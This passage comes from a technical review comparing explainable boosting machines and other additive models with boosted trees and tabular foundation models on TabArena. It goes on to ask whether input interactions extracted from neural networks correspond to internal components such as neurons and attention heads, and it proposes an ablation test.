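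A model's *improvability* on a dataset is the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the model's own. A tabular foundation model is a network that has already been trained on many tables and reads a new dataset's training rows as context. One such model, TabPFNv2, could not handle the larger datasets, so Erickson and colleagues substituted a default random forest's scores on those. On the 33 datasets TabPFNv2 could handle, it beat the other models by a wide margin.

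The EBM's Elo is 240 points below LightGBM's, so we would expect LightGBM to win on about 80% of datasets. Most of that lead comes from tuning and combining configurations, which add 326 points to LightGBM and only 90 to the EBM. With default settings, the EBM scores 1202 and LightGBM 1206, so a comparison with little tuning could easily find no difference between them.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven GAMs with seven common models on 20 datasets, using 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This is compatible with the average disadvantage of GAMs in TabArena, because GAMs can still match the other models' accuracy on many datasets. Billa et al. (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, note that earlier comparisons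 often used small collections of hand-picked datasets, which makes their averages harder to trust.

The leaderboard has changed since 2025. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a secondary copy of a later version, puts the EBM 16th, about 160 Elo points behind LightGBM. The smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean the EBM improved, because Elo also depends on which other models are on the leaderboard.

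Newer foundation models may have moved further ahead. They take all the top places across 19 datasets in Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark*, but none of the 13 models tested is an EBM. XGBoost, another boosted-tree model, scores below logistic regression there, but in TabArena even untuned XGBoost is far ahead of tuned linear models. The size of the foundation models' lead is therefore doubtful.

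### How large are the gaps in error?

The absolute scores look quite different from the ranks. Each entry below again combines tuned configurations, except in the last column, which gives the best result that any of three foundation models achieved in any setting.

| Task | Rows | Columns | EBM | LightGBM | RealMLP | Best foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AUC, higher is better** | | | | | | |
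| Home-equity loans | 10,459 | 24 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| Loan delinquency | 150,000 | 11 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 9 | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.836 | 0.844 |
| Telecom customers | 50,000 | 213 | 0.833 | 0.829 | 0.832 | 0.811 |
| Polish bankruptcies | 5,910 | 65 | 0.964 | 0.957 | 0.963 | 0.981 |
| Coupons for drivers | 12,684 | 25 | 0.807 | 0.845 | 0.849 | 0.846 |
| **RMSE, lower is better** | | | | | | |
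| Healthcare expenses | 1,338 | 7 | 4,499 | 4,512 | 4,535 | 4,508 |
| Aerofoil noise | 1,503 | 6 | 1.935 | 1.451 | 1.109 | 1.074 |
| Miami house prices | 13,776 | 16 | 9,823 | 7,961 | 8,018 | 7,711 |
| Protein structure | 45,730 | 10 | 4.226 | 3.384 | 3.125 | 2.912 |
| Diamond prices | 53,940 | 10 | 612 | 519 | 514 | 535 |

AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. RMSE is the square root of the average squared error.

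The EBM's AUC was within 0.01 of LightGBM's on at least 23 of the 30 two-class tasks, and equal or higher on at least ten. Many of its losses are therefore small, but the Elo score counts a small loss the same as a large one.

A small difference in AUC can matter when both scores are close to 1. On an airline passenger dataset, the EBM reached 0.986 and LightGBM 0.995. The EBM ranked 1.4% of passenger pairs wrongly, almost three times as many as LightGBM.

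Regression tasks, where the models predict a number, are harder for the EBM. Its RMSE was 8% to 33% higher than LightGBM's on at least eight of the 13 tasks.

### When pairs are not enough

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says that GAMs lose accuracy when high-order interactions dominate a dataset, but compete well with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets. However, the number of rows doesn't explain the gaps in TabArena very well, since the EBM does badly on an aerofoil dataset with 1,503 rows and well on a loan dataset with 150,000.

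The number of columns doesn't explain the EBM's large errors either, but it suggests what the model might be missing. The column count for the aerofoil data seems to include the target, which leaves five inputs and ten pairs. An EBM could use all ten, so its large error probably comes from interactions of three or more columns, or from pairwise surfaces that are too coarse. A drug-design dataset has about 1,000 columns and over 500,000 pairs. The EBM's error there is 13% higher than LightGBM's, possibly because it left out useful pairs.

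House prices have an obvious source of higher-order interactions, because location takes up two columns, latitude and longitude. If an extra square metre is worth more in one neighbourhood than in another, the interaction involves three columns, and a pairwise model can only approximate it.

Some gaps between an EBM and a stronger model don't measure how well pairwise models can do. On a three-class dataset of phishing websites, the EBM's log-loss was 0.357, compared with 0.358 for a linear model and 0.247 for LightGBM. Every column is a category, so a linear model with a weight for each category is a full additive model. The EBM's pairwise terms apparently added nothing, perhaps because the software left them out for tasks with more than two classes.

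Additive models can also include a few interactions among three or more columns. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses a tabular foundation model to select pairs and larger interactions. On average, these interactions improved predictions more than the pairs that FAST selected. The test used regression tasks from the PMLB collection, in which Erickson and colleagues found many artificial datasets, including 118 based on physics equations. The gain on real tables could therefore be smaller.

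### What does equal accuracy tell us?

If a pairwise model predicts as well as a deep network, low-order terms are enough to reach that accuracy. But the network may still use higher-order terms that don't improve its predictions.

Whether pairwise interactions seem to be enough for a task depends on which models are compared. On the Polish bankruptcy data, the EBM beats LightGBM and RealMLP, which would suggest that pairwise interactions are enough if only those three were compared. But TabPFNv2 reaches an AUC of 0.981, ranking 1.9% of company pairs wrongly, compared with 3.6% for the EBM. The table therefore contained useful structure that the other models missed, although we don't know whether it involves high-order interactions.

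Results on small datasets are also ambiguous because there may be too few examples for any model to learn a real three-way interaction. The diabetes dataset, for instance, has only 768 rows. If that is too few, a tie shows only that more complicated terms could not improve predictions with the data available.

### Training an additive model to copy a network

We can test the network itself by fitting an additive model to its outputs instead of to the correct answers. This is a form of *distillation*, in which one model learns to imitate another. *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) did this for fully connected networks on five datasets. The larger network had two hidden layers of 512 units each, and the smaller had one hidden layer of eight units.

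The first two result columns below show how well the larger network and its additive copy predict the correct answers. The last two show the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the outputs of each network and its copy.

| Dataset | Larger network | Its additive copy | Difference, larger network | Difference, smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals (RMSE) | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
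| Loan scores (RMSE) | 1.91 | 2.35 | 1.74 | 1.15 |
| Magic (AUC) | 94.1% | 90.8% | 1.78 | 1.12 |
| Pneumonia (AUC) | 82.2% | 82.2% | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| FICO credit risk (AUC) | 79.4% | 79.4% | 0.15 | 0.21 |

Two models can be equally accurate without computing the same function. On the pneumonia data, which Caruana's group had also used in 2015, the network and its copy predict equally well, but their log-odds typically differ by 0.35. A difference of that size can make a patient's predicted odds of dying about 40% higher or 30% lower. The network has therefore learned something non-additive that doesn't help it rank patients. The difference is unlikely to come from a poorly fitted copy, since copies made from trees and from smooth curves both differed from the network by 0.35.

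Whether 0.35 is large depends on how much the network's log-odds vary between patients, which Tan and colleagues don't report. The additive copy reproduces 88% of the variance if the log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, and 97% if the standard deviation is 2.

On bicycle rentals, by contrast, nearly everything the additive copy missed was useful for prediction. The copy's squared error (0.96) is close to the sum of the network's own squared error (0.14) and the squared difference between copy and network (0.85). Adding pairwise terms cut the copy's error from 0.98 to 0.60, or from 0.96 to 0.36 when squared. If the errors still add up in this way, the pairs recovered roughly three-quarters of what was missing. Tan and colleagues also found a three-way interaction between time of day, working day and temperature, which may explain part of the rest.

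The last two columns also show that two networks trained on the same dataset can differ in how much they rely on interactions. On four datasets the smaller network is closer to its additive copy, but on the FICO data the larger network is closer, and it also predicts slightly better.

In another test, the correct answer was an exactly additive function of eight columns, and two other columns were noise. The copies differed from the larger network by 0.07 to 0.08 and from the smaller one by 0.14. By a rough calculation, that leaves less than 1% of the variance unexplained in both cases. These networks became almost purely additive when they had plenty of data and the task was purely additive.

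A close copy can still hide interactions. One of Tan and colleagues' test functions includes the term |x₃|^(2|x₄|), whose average over x₃ is 1/(2|x₄|+1). An additive copy adds that average to its curve for x₄, so the curve partly reflects the interaction between x₃ and x₄.

Related columns are a bigger problem, because the copy is trained only on rows like those in the data. Suppose a table has three yes-or-no columns, and the third records whether the first two differ. A network could ignore the third column and compare the first two, which is a pairwise interaction. An additive copy could still match the network's output on every real row by using the third column alone. If we masked one of the first two columns, the network's output could change while the copy's stayed the same.

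Researchers should run the same test on modern networks. They could fit an EBM to the outputs of RealMLP or TabPFNv2 on the TabArena datasets and report the R², first on real rows and then on rows with some columns masked. The near-ties on loan data would be the most interesting place to start, because similar accuracy doesn't show whether the deep network has also learned a pairwise function.

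## Does sparsity under masking reveal how a network computes?

Interactions depend only on a network's outputs, so a pairwise model could match a deep network on every real and masked row even if the network doesn't work by adding up pairwise terms.

### Two circuits for one function

In the BERT example from the first section, "never" and "fails" each lowered a review's score, but the pair raised it. A simplified version gives a score of −1 for either word alone and 0 for both or neither. Its AND effects are −1 for each word and 2 for the pair.

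Two small networks can compute this. Each word is 1 when present and 0 when masked.

- Circuit A has the hidden units p = ReLU(never + fails) and q = ReLU(never + fails − 1). Its output is −p + 2q.
- Circuit B has the hidden units r = ReLU(never − fails) and s = ReLU(fails − never). Its output is −r − s.

Masking words can't distinguish the circuits, but setting a hidden unit to zero and measuring the effects again can:

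| Network | Effect of "never" | Effect of "fails" | Effect of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either circuit, intact | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Circuit A without p | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Circuit A without q | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Circuit B without r | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Circuit B without s | −1 | 0 | 1 |

In circuit A, unit q is active only when both words are present, and removing it deletes the pair's effect without changing the others. Circuit B compares the two words, and each hidden unit carries one word's effect and half of the pair's, so no single unit can be removed to delete the pair's effect alone. The pair's effect is therefore an internal step in circuit A but only a summary of the outputs in circuit B.

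Trained networks can also have the same interactions but compute differently. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports experiments on 30 small recurrent networks that track the parity of a binary sequence with 100% accuracy. To find which hidden units carry the parity, the researchers copied activations from a run on another sequence. The smallest set of units for which this worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. If masking a bit means setting it to 0, every masked sequence is another binary sequence, so networks that are right on all of them have identical interactions for the predicted bit.

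Looking inside a single network may not settle how it computes either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that reproduced the same network's behaviour with zero error, and several different algorithms that matched its internal computation perfectly under a causal test.

### Are interactions more fundamental than neurons?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that they are, because the entire network encodes them and they transfer better than neurons do. The two circuits show why outputs can't support the claim that the entire network encodes an interaction. Circuit A keeps the pair's effect in one hidden unit and circuit B spreads it over two, but their interactions are the same. Finding out whether an interaction has a location requires changing something inside the network.

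The comparison of transfer is also uneven. Zhang and colleagues measure how often interactions recur, but their main text and methods describe no matching measurement for neurons. Interactions are also easier to match across models because researchers name them after the input, so "never, fails" refers to the same two words in every model. The fifth neuron of one network has no natural counterpart in another, so a fair test would first match neurons, or groups of neurons, by what they respond to and what they do.

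In their discussion, Zhang and colleagues accept that the interactions are "not fully equivalent to the true function" of the network. They describe the interactions as a projection of the network's inference patterns, which may take other forms. This more modest position is compatible with both circuits.

You therefore can't tell how simple a mechanism is from the number of interactions. Suppose a single ReLU neuron adds up ten inputs, each 1 when present and 0 when masked, and subtracts 4. It has 638 nonzero AND effects, one for every set of five or more inputs. A list of interactions still constrains the mechanism, because any correct account of the network has to reproduce the same outputs.

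### Interactions between attention heads

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads each, and the 231 high-school US history questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark.

The researchers studied layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 as separate groups, each with 96 heads. For each group, they chose 5,000 random subsets of heads to keep. For each subset, they set the outputs of the group's other heads to zero and measured accuracy on 120 questions. They then used ProxySPEX to choose which heads to keep at three levels of pruning, and tested the pruned models on the remaining 111 questions.

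In all three groups and at every level, these models were more accurate than those pruned with LASSO, which gives each head a separate score. They also beat the best of 5,000 random subsets of the same size. Considering interactions between heads therefore seems to help identify which heads a model can do without. The accuracies appear only in a chart, and one test question is worth 0.9 percentage points, so it's hard to say how large the advantage is.

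Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, also accounted for much more of the fitted function in deeper layers. The scaling used in the procedure probably doesn't explain this increase, though it could contribute to the interactions. After removing heads, the researchers scaled up the layer's remaining output, so each head's contribution depended on how many others in its layer were left. But the scaling was the same at every depth, and by a rough calculation it would put only about 3% of the variance into interactions if the heads' effects otherwise simply added up. Removing late heads may also change accuracy less, which would make the single-head effects smaller and the interactions' share larger.

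We can't tell from either result which words interact. The measured output is accuracy over 120 questions, not the model's response to one prompt. More importantly, interactions between components can occur without interactions between inputs, and vice versa. Both circuits above add up their hidden units, so the hidden units don't interact, although the words do. Conversely, if a single word's signal passes through two heads in a row, removing either head removes the signal, so the heads have an AND relation even though the word has only a single-unit effect.

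GPT-2 has AND relations of this kind. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) tested it on completing a sentence with the right one of two names. The paper paired each attention head in one group with each earlier head that supplies that group with information. In all 36 pairs, removing either head made the other less useful. Some heads act as backups instead. One head hurt performance in the intact model but helped after the researchers removed the heads that normally write the name.

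### Small circuits of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for small sets of neurons that control a particular behaviour. One task was to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are". In Llama 3.1 8B, they kept the activations of a few neurons and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average over a dataset. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of its preference for the right verb form. The attention layers kept running normally, so these neurons are not the whole mechanism.

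"Sparse" here means that the network needs few neurons for a task, not that few combinations of input words affect the output. Neither kind of sparsity guarantees the other.

Arora and colleagues come closer to linking the two in their study of state capitals. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the instruction-tuned version of the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They found 257 neurons that strongly influenced the answer, selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

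The six groups match categories that Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model using a different internal representation. This is some evidence that internal structure can also transfer between models, at least when researchers compare groups by function rather than individual neurons.

*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) studies interactions between internal features directly. A *sparse autoencoder* describes a network's activations as a sum of a few learned features. PolySAE adds products of two or three features, so that "star" and "coffee" together can produce something that neither produces alone, such as the brand Starbucks. Pushing a model's activations along these interaction directions moved its output towards the combined meaning. But these interactions are between features inside the model rather than between inputs, and a feature such as "coffee" may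 depend on many input words.

### Measuring interactions before and after pruning

*How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai group, is the study that most directly connects internal changes to input interactions. The researchers removed parts of 12 networks and extracted the interactions again. They counted an interaction as preserved if it was still among those extracted and had the same sign.

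For two image classifiers, they removed more and more parameters:

| Network | Parameters removed | Accuracy | Orders 1–3 preserved | Orders 4 and above preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | Up to 14.6% | About 92% | 82% | 30% |
| VGG-19 | Up to 59.8% | About 92% | 82% | 30% |
| ResNet-56 | 39.7% | About 10% | 10% | 1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.4% | About 10% | 10% | 1% |

The preserved shares are measured by total effect size, and the published figures combine both networks. With ten classes, 10% accuracy is no better than guessing.

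In four language models and six larger image classifiers, researchers removed either one block of layers or a random 3–15% of the hidden dimensions throughout the network. When this barely affected the test loss, about 70% of the low-order effects and 15% of the high-order effects remained. When it greatly increased the loss, about 40% and 10% remained.

Li and colleagues conclude that losing low-order interactions directly causes the drop in performance. But the interactions add up to the network's output, so a large fall in the correct class's score must change the interactions. That change describes the drop in more detail and is not a separate cause of it. High-order AND effects may also disappear first simply because they amplify small changes in the output.

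The results also suggest that it is hard to remove one interaction cleanly. Even the least harmful removals eliminated about 30% of the low-order effects. Blocks of layers and random sets of dimensions are probably too large to correspond to individual interactions.

The main experiments differ in what they change and what they link:

| Study | What the researchers change | Do they link an input interaction to particular components? |
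|---|---|---|
| Butler and colleagues | Attention heads, set to zero | No, the interactions are between heads |
| *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* | Individual heads and groups of heads | No, the interactions are between heads |
| Arora and colleagues | Neuron activations, averaged or rescaled | No, they link components to behaviour without extracting input interactions |
| Koromilas and colleagues | Activations, pushed along learned interaction directions | No, the interactions are between internal features |
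| Li and colleagues | Parameters, blocks and hidden dimensions | Only in total for each order |

### A test that would establish the link

A direct test would use an extracted interaction to predict which internal change removes it and leaves the others intact. It could work like this for a pair of words in a prompt with ten units:

1. Choose a pair whose AND effect is large and similar under several baselines. Calculate it directly from the outputs, without an AND-OR split.
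2. Record each component's activation with both words present, with each one alone and with neither. Apply the AND formula to these four numbers. In circuit A, this gives 0 for p and 1 for q, so q is the candidate.
3. Before changing anything, write down the prediction. If the component carries only this interaction, removing it should change the output by the size of the pair's effect on the 256 masked inputs that contain both words. The other 768 outputs should stay the same.
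4. Remove the component, run all 1,024 masked inputs again and compare the outputs with the prediction.
5. Repeat the test with other interactions, and with randomly chosen components that affect the output about as much.

The internal change has to be the same for every masked input. Otherwise the test is trivial, because a researcher could subtract the pair's effect from the final output whenever both words are present.

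For circuit B, the same calculation gives −1 for both r and s. Each unit also responds to one word alone, so the calculation correctly predicts that removing either unit will damage another effect. If many interactions in trained networks were like this one, and removing a small set of components could never eliminate one without damaging other effects, that would be evidence for Zhang and colleagues' claim that the entire network encodes the interactions.

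A single failure would prove less, because other components can compensate. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing the five attention heads that most clearly continued repeated text destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of that ability, depending on the model. A component can also serve several functions. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the circuits for all six tasks tested in Llama-3.2-3B shared three attention heads, so removing one of them could disturb many unrelated effects.

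The measured effect also depends on the method of removal. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compares setting a circuit to zero with copying its activations from one prompt into a run on another. On five examples, the effects measured by the two methods differed by 0.224 to 0.852, where 1 means that copying fully restored the original behaviour. Researchers should therefore choose the method in advance and report results from at least one alternative.

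Clean removals are sometimes possible. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), removing one small part of a layer's attention weights greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing the other parts of the same kind had no distinguishable effect on this pattern. However, the experiment didn't start from an interaction between input words.

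None of these studies has run the full test, and no one else appears to have published it. The Dallas question would be a good place to start. Researchers could measure the interaction between "capital" and "Dallas" in the score for "Austin", then suppress the "say a capital" neuron. If that neuron carries the interaction, the pair's effect should shrink while the other effects on the score stay about the same. With ten words as units, the test would take 2,048 short runs of the model.
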